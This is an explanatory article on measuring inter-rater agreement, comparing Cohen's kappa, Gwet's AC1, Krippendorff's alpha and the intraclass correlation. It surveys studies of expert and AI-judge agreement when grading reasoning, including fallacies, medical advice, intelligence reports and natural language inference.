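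That can't be the whole explanation. The same judges also marked the same answers as legally correct or incorrect. Chance agreement was again 74.7%, but they agreed 94.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.771. So they did agree less about support, perhaps because the difference between full and partial support is a matter of degree.

The researchers also checked whether the disagreements mattered for training. They had used one judge's labels to build 1,220 pairs of better and worse answers. Under the other judges' labels, the same answer was still better in 91.7% of the pairs. But most pairs depended only on whether the AI had tried to answer at all, and 99.8% of those kept the same order. By subtraction, only about 62% of the other 263 pairs did, although very few reversed.

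### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the coefficient *AC1* to remedy the prevalence problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. With two labels, that term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items the graders flag. With K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it as the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the labels, divided by K − 1. This chance term never exceeds 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

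Gwet assumes that graders are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest. He estimates how often they guess from how evenly they use the labels, and takes uneven use as a sign of little guessing. Where errors were rare, the chance term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82 = 0.88. Where errors were common, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. The legal judges' labels for support, which gave a kappa of 0.379, would give an AC1 of about 0.83.

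Supporters of AC1 think its figures fit common sense better than kappa's. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports that four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. One of those pairs had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The paper argues that clinicians need reliability figures they can trust. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet also objects that Cohen's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the two graders' ratings are independent. The ratings of two competent people looking at the same item should not be independent.

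The main objection to AC1 is that it uses the wrong quantity, 2p(1 − p), for chance agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that this is the probability that two independent graders who flag steps at the same rate will *disagree*. It falls as the labels become more lopsided, while chance agreement becomes more likely. Suppose each grader flags ten of the 100 steps and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 80 steps, the fewest possible when each flags ten. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

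Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated graders who ignored the items and applied each label at random 80% of the time. AC1 averaged 0.53, while a Fleiss-type kappa stayed close to zero. They don't call either the right measure, because the two measure different things, but they advise teams to choose one before seeing the results. AC1 seems a poor choice when the job is to find rare errors, since it can be high even when graders agree on almost none of them. With two graders and two labels, a team could publish the four counts in the table above, from which readers can calculate any coefficient.

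### Scores, gaps and sets of labels

Real projects rarely have two graders who label everything. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows any number of graders and missing grades:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The team also chooses a *distance function*, which defines how far apart two labels are. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two graders, but the two measures differ if one grader is much stricter, because alpha pools how often the graders use each label, while Cohen's kappa keeps each grader's frequencies separate. On a scale of 1 to 5, the distance could be the squared difference, so a 4 and a 5 are 1 apart, and a 1 and a 5 are 16 apart. *Weighted kappa* gives similar partial credit for near misses when there are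 two graders.

Graders may also tick several faults for one argument. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced a measure for comparing such sets. It divides the number of labels the graders share by the number of distinct labels they used between them, then multiplies the result by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. If one grader ticks "invalid step" and "missing evidence" and another ticks only "invalid step", their similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The *MASI distance* is therefore 2/3, which a team can use when calculating alpha. A plain match-or-mismatch rule would count the pair as complete disagreement.

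Another approach treats every possible label as a yes-or-no question, but then the length of the list matters. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people looked for 31 kinds of bias, such as cherry picking and faulty analogy, in four sentences from the news. Nobody used 20 of the 31 labels. With the full list, percent agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.90. Removing the unused labels lowered these to 76% and 0.65 but left the Fleiss-type coefficient at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to draw conclusions about these graders, but the example shows that a longer checklist can raise some measures even when graders agree no more about which biases are present.

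For numerical scores, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between graders + remaining variance)

This version measures absolute agreement. Another measures consistency and leaves out the variance between graders, so a grader who is always harsher than the rest doesn't lower the result. If one grader scores four arguments 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and another scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9, consistency is perfect at 1.00 but absolute agreement is 0.27. Consistency is enough for ranking arguments, but a team that rejects everything below 6 needs absolute agreement.

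| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Always, next to another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, one unordered label per item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more graders, equal numbers of grades per item |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, ordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing grades, ordered labels or sets of labels |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores |

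### Carelessness or two schools?

Suppose two doctors each flag 50 of 100 steps in medical arguments. They flag the same 35 and accept the same 35, so they agree on 70 and kappa is 0.40. They may have the same standards but each make random mistakes on nearly one step in five. Or they may have different standards and make no mistakes. The first might flag all 15 steps that apply a trial's results to older patients, which the second accepts, while the second flags all 15 that ignore side effects, which the first accepts. The counts are the same in both cases, so every coefficient calculated from them is the same.

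Reading the 30 disputed steps might reveal the pattern. The team could also measure *self-agreement*, which is how consistently one grader labels the same item twice. Doctors who each slip on nearly one step in five will repeat only about 70 of their 100 verdicts, which is about as often as they agree with each other. Doctors who each apply a different but settled standard will repeat nearly all of theirs.

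Teams seldom check whether graders repeat their own verdicts when they grade the same item again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that this self-agreement data is missing from the human annotations in existing benchmarks. Without it, a kappa of 0.40 between two graders is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how high it could have been. If each grader repeats only 70% of their own verdicts, better instructions about standards won't raise the kappa much.

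Haldar and Hockenmaier measured self-agreement in three language models used as automated judges. Each model judged three times, with the same instructions, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Alpha across each model's three runs was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. On a second task, choosing the better of two conversations, the steadiest model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These open models are now well behind the best, so newer judges may be steadier.

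A grader can have high self-agreement and still hold an indefensible view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Repeating a question reveals only changes in a grader's answers, so it misses errors the grader makes every time. Graders who remember their first answer can also seem more consistent than they are.

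### Averaging several graders

If individual graders are unreliable, a team can average their scores. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* uses to show why longer tests are more dependable, predicts the gain. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k graders is:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single-grader reliability of 0.4 rises to 0.67 (1.2 ÷ 1.8) with three graders and 0.80 (2.4 ÷ 3) with six, and it takes 14 graders to reach 0.90.

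The formula assumes that the graders all measure the same quality, with errors that are about the same size and unrelated to one another. If all six graders score long arguments too high, the average will be too high as well, and adding more graders with the same bias won't correct it. If the graders belong to two schools of thought, the average depends on how many the team hired from each. An argument that half the graders score 9 and the other half score 1 averages 5, although no grader thinks it deserves a 5. An argument that everyone considers mediocre gets the same average.

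### Splitting the variance

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as a sum of several effects and estimates how much of the variance comes from each. Two of these effects are the quality of the argument and the overall strictness of the grader. A third is the *interaction* between grader and item, as when a grader is unusually hard on a particular kind of argument. The last is momentary noise from causes such as tiredness. These invented figures give two groups of graders the same reliability for different reasons.

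| Source of variance | Careless graders | Two schools |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 4 | 4 |
| Strictness of graders | 1 | 1 |
| Grader-item interaction | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Momentary noise | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliability of one grader | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of an average of six | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between a grader's first and second scores | 0.50 | 0.94 |

One grader's reliability is the variance between items divided by the total variance, or 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Averaging over six graders divides the remaining variance of 6 by six, so reliability rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For the two schools, 0.80 means only that another six graders drawn from the same mixture would probably produce similar averages.

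If each grader sees each item only once, we can't separate the interaction from the noise. The two combine into a single figure of 5, so the two groups look identical. A second round of grading, on at least a sample of the items, separates the interaction from the noise.

The theory also helps a team decide what to pay for. Stanford AIMS Lab applies it to ranking AI systems, where the sample of test questions is another source of error. The coefficient for such a ranking is

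G = Vₛ ÷ (Vₛ + Vₛq/n + Vₛg/k + Vᵣ/nk)

where Vₛ is the variance between systems, Vₛq and Vₛg are the interactions of systems with questions and with graders, Vᵣ is the remaining variance, n is the number of questions and k is the number of graders. Suppose these variances are 1, 4, 0.5 and 10. With 100 questions and one grader, G is 0.61. Ten times as many questions would raise it only to 0.66, whereas two more graders would raise it to 0.81.

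### Do the customary cut-offs work?

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these limits were arbitrary. Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for alpha, with at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that people generally accept a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 and consider one above 0.8 strong.

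How much disagreement each of these limits allows depends on how often graders flag a step. At an alpha of 0.80, two graders can disagree on about ten steps in 100 if they flag half of them, but on fewer than four if they flag a tenth. At the lower limit of 0.667, the figures are about 17 and six. Graders looking for rare errors therefore have to agree much more closely to reach the same alpha, whether or not their work requires it.

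Small samples make the labels even less certain. With 100 steps, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which spans four of Landis and Koch's categories. Teams also usually apply the cut-offs to the reliability of a single grader, even when they will use only the graders' average. Six graders with an individual reliability of 0.40 would fall below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs, though their average might be reliable enough.

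Applying Landis and Koch's scale to AC1 is worse. Vach and Gerke say nobody should do it, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate things in videos, still does. It reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879 between two rounds of quality checks, and uses the scale to call agreement substantial to near-perfect. If the checkers had only two options, those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.65. In the example of bias in the news, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83 given how often the three people used each label, so even the worst possible result would have counted as almost perfect on the scale.

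Passonneau holds that how much agreement is enough depends on how the data will be used. That seems right, but it means a team has to do more than look up a threshold. A coefficient high enough to estimate how often a system reasons badly may be far too low to decide whether a particular argument is faulty.

### High agreement and correctness

Even a perfect coefficient doesn't show that the labels are right. The formulas use only the graders' labels, so if two graders who agreed on everything both swapped "faulty" and "sound" throughout, kappa would still be 1.

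James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. A rule such as "flag every step that cites no source" would settle most of the doctors' disputes, but they would then accept a badly reasoned step with a citation and reject a valid deduction without one.

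## How often do experts agree when they grade reasoning?

Before a team sets a target such as a kappa of 0.8, it helps to know how closely experts have agreed. Researchers have measured agreement about fallacies, medical advice, intelligence reports and long technical solutions. Agreement ranged from nearly unanimous on whether a computer program works to weak on which fallacy a passage contains, partly because researchers set up the grading differently.

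### Naming fallacies

Logicians have named and defined fallacies since Aristotle, but graders still disagree when identifying them. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) collected agreement figures from earlier projects. When graders decided only whether a comment attacked a person instead of an argument (an *ad hominem*), two groups of six workers reached a kappa of 0.79. Agreement was lower in projects with more kinds of fallacy. One on American political debates reported an alpha between 0.46 and 0.60, and one on online discussions reported a kappa of 0.515. In a project where graders marked the exact passages that used each propaganda technique, agreement was 0.26 at first and rose to as much as 0.60 after they reconciled their differences.

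Those projects mostly treated disagreement as noise and settled on one label. Helwe and colleagues think that is a mistake, because two labels can be equally good. In one of their examples, a voter argues that his favourite candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next. Graders may call this false causality, since the first victory doesn't cause the second, or causal oversimplification, since a past winner does have some advantage but many other things matter too. Their answer key accepts either label. It can also accept "no fallacy", so nobody loses marks for leaving a doubtful passage alone. Labelling 200 texts this way took 130 person-hours, and 65 passages had at least two acceptable labels.

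They then asked four other people to label 20 of the texts, and scored their labels with F1, which combines the share of a person's labels that were acceptable with the share of the fallacies they found. A perfect score is 1. The four averaged 0.75 on whether a passage was fallacious, 0.35 on which of three broad families the fallacy belonged to, and 0.19 on its exact type. When each person's labels served as the answer key for the other three, the scores for exact type fell to between 0.09 and 0.14. Scores against the official key may have been higher partly because it accepts alternative labels. With so few people and texts these numbers are rough, but they fit the pattern in the earlier projects, where people agreed that something was wrong more often than they agreed on what to call it.

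Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, put far more work into reaching agreement. For their dataset, FAINA, two experts searched 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health for 20 types of fallacy. They worked in five rounds, which grew from 60 posts to 720. After each round they discussed their differences, corrected mistakes and kept both labels where each reading was plausible. The process took about 380 person-hours. Final agreement was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on their type, as measured by gamma, which corrects for chance and allows for overlapping passages.

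Discussion raised the experts' agreement in every round, but by less each time, because they increasingly agreed beforehand. Agreement after discussion stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 for the location of fallacies and between 0.5 and 0.6 for their type. In the last round, the experts were also less willing to concede, which Ramponi and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of the fallacies' nuances. These scores were calculated after the experts had corrected their slips, so two experts who never spoke to each other would probably agree less.

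| Type | What the grader looks for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | 0.71 |
| Slogan | A short, rousing phrase | 0.71 |
| Ad hominem | An excessive attack on a person or group | 0.67 |
| False dilemma | Two options presented as the only ones | 0.56 |
| Hasty generalization | A conclusion from an unrepresentative sample | 0.50 |
| Evading the burden of proof | A claim with no support | 0.43 |
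| Vagueness | Unclear or shifting words | 0.37 |
| Cherry picking | Favourable evidence chosen, the rest dismissed | 0.34 |

Experts may agree more on slogans than on cherry picking partly because a grader can see a slogan on the page, but to spot cherry picking has to know what evidence the writer left out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts reached only 0.44 on loaded language, which is also on the page. The figure for cherry picking is also based on only 94 marked passages. Slogans and expressions of doubt are hardly errors of reasoning, so the best scores in the table are weak evidence of how well experts agree on bad arguments.

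### Medical advice

Graders for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical chatbots, answer a simpler question. A physician reads a conversation, the chatbot's response and a written criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

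The physicians would often have agreed by chance, because they answered "met" 77% of the time. The figures imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.37. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians are lower, at 55% to 75%, probably because its score gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight. Automated judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. On that kind of score, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a language model and 0.672 for physicians.

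Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that came from neither. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh or lenient graders do not explain the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably.

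Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty some of the conversations contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They split on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and on 13.2% where there was none. One possible reason unsettled medical questions added so little disagreement is that physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. If so, the result doesn't show that they agree about the treatment.

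These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the rest could be inconsistency, settled differences of opinion or both. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that much of it is inconsistency. They cite research on borderline breast biopsies in which agreement was 48% and pathologists who saw the same biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

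### Scoring a model when dermatologists disagree

Disagreement among graders also affects how good a model appears to be. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses, out of 419 possibilities. For one photograph, two of six dermatologists ranked hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, alone in first place, and one ranked melanoma, a dangerous cancer, alone there. Four, including the two who favoured hemangioma, ranked melanoma lower or tied it with other conditions, and one left it out.

 

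Two models each offered three guesses for this photograph. Both included hemangioma, but only the second included melanoma. If the gold label is hemangioma, both models count as right, which hides that the first missed a possible cancer. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of probabilities compatible with the six opinions, took the most likely condition in each set as the answer, and checked how often each model's guesses included it. The first model scored 70% and the second 100%.

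Assuming a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, the most likely condition was uncertain in at least a quarter of cases in the dataset. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible answers counted as correct, and the usual method of scoring against one label typically overstated accuracy. The ranking of the four models changed when they also had to get the second and third most likely conditions right. The size of these effects depends on how much the researchers chose to trust the dermatologists. Their method also can't separate mistakes from the effects of photographs that show too little, and a doctor in a clinic could have asked questions or ordered a test.

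*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split evenly between two labels, each has a 50% chance of matching whichever becomes the gold label, the same as a random guess. A low human score on a contested test is therefore weak evidence that the humans lack skill.

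### Intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies grade whole arguments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required standards for analysts' reasoning. The nine standards include describing sources properly, considering alternatives and arguing logically. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), graders score a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard.

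In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people who had experience marking essays used eight of the standards to grade 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They first spent two hours practising and settling disagreements about what the standards meant. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation for one grader's total score and for the average of several graders' total scores.

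| Number of graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The researchers recommended at least three graders. The gains from adding more are close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

Dropping the standard on visual information, which suited these reports poorly, raised the reliability of three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of graders would. Some graders felt that the standards rewarded a report for having the right headings, and one pointed out that a writer who explained a probability badly could score lower than one who didn't explain it at all. Averaging the graders' scores can't fix these problems, and the experiment didn't test whether the reports with high scores were better reasoned. The graders were also new to the standards, and real intelligence problems are harder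 and less self-contained than those in the experiment.

### Long solutions

In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), experts checked each sentence of arguments written by two older language models and flagged any that were illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. The models had argued for both possible answers to 113 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language whose grammar a computer program can check.

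| Subject | Experts per sentence | Sentences | None objected | One objected | Two or more objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | 268 | 119 | 45 | 104 |
| Evidence law | 3 | 254 | 104 | 58 | 92 |
| Lojban | 2 | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 |
| Surgery | 2 | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 |

The two experts disagreed on 16% of the Lojban sentences and 20% of the surgical ones, giving kappas of about 0.65 and 0.56. The legal figures aren't comparable because there were three lawyers, and the last column includes sentences that two rejected and one accepted. Some of their disagreements therefore don't show in the table.

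Even the Lojban experts disagreed about some of the rules. One argued that neither answer was correct in 18 of the 48 Lojban questions, because both answers broke certain rules of sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers are divided over whether breaking such rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. Using a program to apply the rules consistently wouldn't settle whether speakers ought to accept them.

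Doctors agreed much less with the answer key to a set of medical exam questions. They answered 319 multiple-choice questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each, and each doctor matched the key 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned doctors chose the official answer. This is probably partly because Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong, which would tend to pick out questions with a doubtful key as well as hard ones. Also, most of the doctors worked in Britain, while the exam assumed American practice.

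The doctors could also read GPT-4's answer, which may have swayed them. Partway through, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on these questions. One doctor answered all 319 questions. After the warning, that doctor's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other doctors' agreement hardly changed.

Disputes were rarer elsewhere in the project. The two reviewers disagreed with each other or with the original verdict on whether the program worked in 32 of about 650 programming problems. A single failed test can settle that question. Science experts, most of them with PhDs, disputed the official answer to seven of 198 difficult questions, but they had read a worked solution first, which may have made them more likely to accept the answer. Even when AI-written explanations reached the right verdict, the programming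 reviewers found problems in half of them.

### Errors that experts overlook

A grader who flags nothing may have approved the reasoning or may not have checked it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied scientists as they read AI answers to questions about their own papers. First, two scientists and an AI developer described the faults in 68 answers in their own words. They produced 49 different descriptions, only 20 of which came from both the scientists and the developer. For an answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also saw that the tests were in the wrong order. The team merged the descriptions into a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

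Ten more scientists then graded answers about their own papers, first without the list and then with questions based on it. Without the list, all ten noticed that the AI had misinterpreted something, but only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, compared with eight when they used the list. No two scientists graded the same answers, so their agreement can't be measured. But two graders who both missed a false citation would count as agreeing, and if only one of them had a checklist and so caught it, they would seem to disagree about the standard.

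### Task or study design?

The scores can't simply be ranked, since they come from different measures and different kinds of grading.

| What experts judged | Result | Design choices that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fallacy in a post | Gamma 0.54 | The experts had already discussed their differences |
| Whether a medical response meets a criterion | Kappa about 0.37 | Some conversations left out information |
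| Whether a sentence about surgery is flawed | Kappa about 0.56 | Half of the arguments defended the wrong answer |
| Quality of an intelligence report | Intraclass correlation 0.37 for one grader | One standard suited the reports poorly |
| Whether a program works | About 5% disputed | Reviewers could run test cases |
| Whether a science answer is right | About 4% disputed | Reviewers read a worked solution first |

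The two medical results show how much a study's design can affect measured agreement. In both, doctors gave yes-or-no verdicts on AI-written text, but one kappa is 50% higher than the other. The arguments for wrong answers probably contained many obvious errors, whereas most of the HealthBench responses met their criteria.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence about the task. Two experts with the same instructions and hours of discussion agreed twice as well on doubt as on cherry picking. Programming is probably a real exception too, because a failed test gives reviewers something to check, which they lack when they dispute a diagnosis from a photograph. The missing context in HealthBench is an intermediate case. It made the physicians' task harder, but whoever wrote the conversations could have supplied it. With cherry picking, rewording the grader's instructions wouldn't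 reveal what evidence a post's author had left out.

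## How can a mistake be separated from a defensible difference?

Knowing how often graders disagree isn't enough to tell which of the disputed labels are mistakes. One way to find out is to ask the graders whether they still believe the labels they gave. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* for a small reasoning task called *natural language inference*. A grader reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

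### Asking graders to check themselves

Four graders (one of the researchers and some master's students in computational linguistics) labelled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier graders had disagreed. They could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence. Each grader spent about 26 hours on the work, and together they wrote 1,933 explanations.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had graders choose labels and write an explanation for each one. At least a month later, each grader read everyone's explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The study counts a label as an error if nobody who chose it still endorses the explanation they wrote for it.

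In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents each for preprints (advertising inserts). The second says preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Its author, later | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is $5 for a piece of newspaper | Rejects it | All reject it |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Accepts it | All accept it |
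| Neutral | The text doesn't give the maximum cost | Accepts it | All accept it |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects it | Two accept it, one rejects it |

Only the "neutral" label remains. The entailment label was probably a slip, since the grader who chose it later accepted the explanations for both other labels. The contradiction label is a harder case, because two other graders found its explanation reasonable and it counts as an error only because the grader who chose it changed their mind.

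Graders' explanations can reveal mistakes that might pass for unusual opinions if only the labels were recorded. For a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia, one grader justified the label "entailment" by saying that the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation seems to belong to a different item.

### How much of the disagreement was error?

Agreement on the original labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35, using the MASI distance because graders could choose several labels. Alpha rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that the graders who chose them still endorsed, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three graders endorsed. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, since removing labels that other graders reject also removes disagreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of real mistakes,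 although the graders had read one another's explanations by then and some may have deferred to the others.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained a self-identified error. That figure probably counts any explanation that its author rejected. By their stricter definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, so no more than about a quarter of the items can contain one. After people withdrew their own mistakes, the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.5, so much of the variation remained.

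Graders withdrew 18% of their explanations for "contradiction" and 16% of those for "entailment", but only 6% of those for "neutral". They often kept a "neutral" label that their colleagues rejected. "Neutral" may be the easiest label to defend, because a grader can nearly always point to something the first sentence leaves out.

### Can anyone else find the errors?

The researchers also tested whether other people or programs could identify the labels that the original annotators would reject. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

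| How the labels were ranked | Self-identified errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| How confidently a small model learned each label in training | 24 |
| How few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label | 35 |
| How few of the four graders had chosen it | 42 |
| GPT-4's opinion of the explanations | 46 |
| How few approvals the explanations got from the other graders | 47 |

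GPT-4 did far better than the older automatic method, though it had the advantage of reading the explanations. Its average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was 31.3, compared with 46.5 for the other graders' approvals. The best score, 50.4, came from ranking labels by how few of the four graders had chosen them and breaking ties with the small model.

Later work doesn't show clear progress. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested four open models, and the best had an average precision of 26.8. Comparing this with GPT-4's result is unfair, because the open models judged explanations they had written themselves for each label, without seeing the graders' reasons. Today's leading models are much stronger and may well do better.

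Three of the four models wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, and the fourth did so on most items. Being able to explain a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is defensible. Asking several models doesn't reproduce a panel of people either. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) reports that groups of models can assign labels in similar overall proportions to people, but that their disagreements follow different patterns.

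Even the other graders, who had done the same task and read the same explanations, were wrong about more than half of the 100 labels they most suspected of being mistakes. To do much better, a model would have to predict who will change their mind, which depends on the person as well as the label.

### Stubborn and persuadable graders

By this definition, a grader who never backs down makes no errors, however bad their reasons, while one who gives way to every objection makes many.

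Chew and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they reanalysed the data. In their model, a typical grader rejected about 7% of their own explanations, while a fairly stubborn one (one standard deviation below average) would reject about 2% and a fairly persuadable one about 21%. There was almost no variation between items. With only four graders these figures are rough, but they suggest that whether a label became an "error" depended much more on who wrote it than on which sentences it was about.

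People can also reject their earlier explanations for reasons other than a mistake. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that a grader's understanding of a concept changes as the work goes on. A grader may therefore apply a new standard a month later and reject a label that was reasonable under the old one. Few teams collect the data to check this. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported whether graders gave the same labels a second time.

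Splitting the second round into two steps would help. Graders could first relabel each item without seeing anyone's explanations, which would show how consistent they are. They could then read the explanations, which would show how often an argument changes their minds. VariErr combined the two steps, so we can't tell from its results whether a grader noticed a slip or was convinced by a colleague.

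Among the five doctors who disagreed about the stroke drug, a doctor who had misread the age limit would probably correct the label without help. One who had not seen a recent trial in older patients might change it only after reading a colleague's explanation. VariErr would record both original labels as errors, but the second doctor reasoned well from what she knew. A doctor who wants data from older patients would presumably keep the same label in both steps.

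Asking the other graders instead means a stubborn grader can no longer veto a correction, but it brings back a form of majority rule. In another VariErr pair, the first statement is that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness, and the second is that they "will be delighted" to see how sad it is. One grader labelled this an entailment and stood by the label, but two of the other three rejected that grader's explanation. They had a point, since people don't always do what they can do. The same rule would remove a correct label if only one grader understood the item. It is less strict than an ordinary vote, because graders may accept an explanation for a label they would not choose themselves. An average of 1.28 labels per item remained after it was applied.

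Zuo and colleagues tested whether removing self-identified errors brings labels closer to what people in general think, as it should if the errors are noise. They trained two small language models to predict how 100 crowd workers had labelled other pairs. Removing the errors from the training data made the predictions worse, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, rose from 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. This doesn't prove that the removed labels were sound, because crowd workers make mistakes too, and removing labels makes the training data look more certain, which hurts predictions on items that divide people.

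Other researchers have used the data without the check. In the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), teams were asked to predict VariErr's first-round labels, so a system could gain points by predicting labels that annotators later withdrew.

### Separating interpretation from inconsistency

Chew and colleagues try to make the distinction statistically. Like generalizability theory, their framework divides the variation in grades into parts, but it also allows each grader to have their own correct answer. The label that grader i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

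label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Their examples are about whether a remark is offensive.

| Term | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The interpretation that people share | Most people find the remark rude |
| δᵢⱼ | One grader's settled departure from it | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
| βⱼ | Difficulty that affects everyone | Without context, nobody can settle on a label for "Oh, that's just perfect" |
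| ρᵢ | A grader's lasting habits | Someone who considers sarcasm offensive keeps failing to notice it |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | Someone labels an insult differently on one occasion |

If there is one shared truth, μⱼ, any departure from it is an error. If graders can legitimately differ, each grader's standard is μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, and only a departure from that is an error. The person who keeps missing sarcasm is therefore wrong by their own standard, even though they give the same answer every time.

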